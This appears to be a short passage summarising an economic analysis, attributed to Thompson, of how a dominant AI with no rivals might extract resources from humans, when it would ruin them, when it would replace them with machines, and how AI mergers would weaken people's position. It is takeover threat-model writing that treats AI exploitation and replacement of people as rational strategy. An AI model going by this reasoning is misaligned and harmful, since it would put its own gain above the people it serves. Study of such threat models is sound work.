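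Even an AI with no rivals could gain by leaving people enough to keep producing. Suppose it can either take 100 once and ruin them, or take 40 every year. Taking 40 every year is better for the AI if it values each year's takings at more than 60% of the previous year's. An AI with no long-term stake in human output might still pay people in advance for goods they would otherwise not produce. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if humans can neither punish the AI nor escape, and the AI is short-sighted.

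These results depend on humans producing something that the AI cannot get with fewer resources without them. If people produce 100 units a year and machines using the same land and energy could produce 150, a patient AI would have good reason to invest in replacing the people. A merger between AI systems would weaken people's position further by removing the rival systems they could have moved to.
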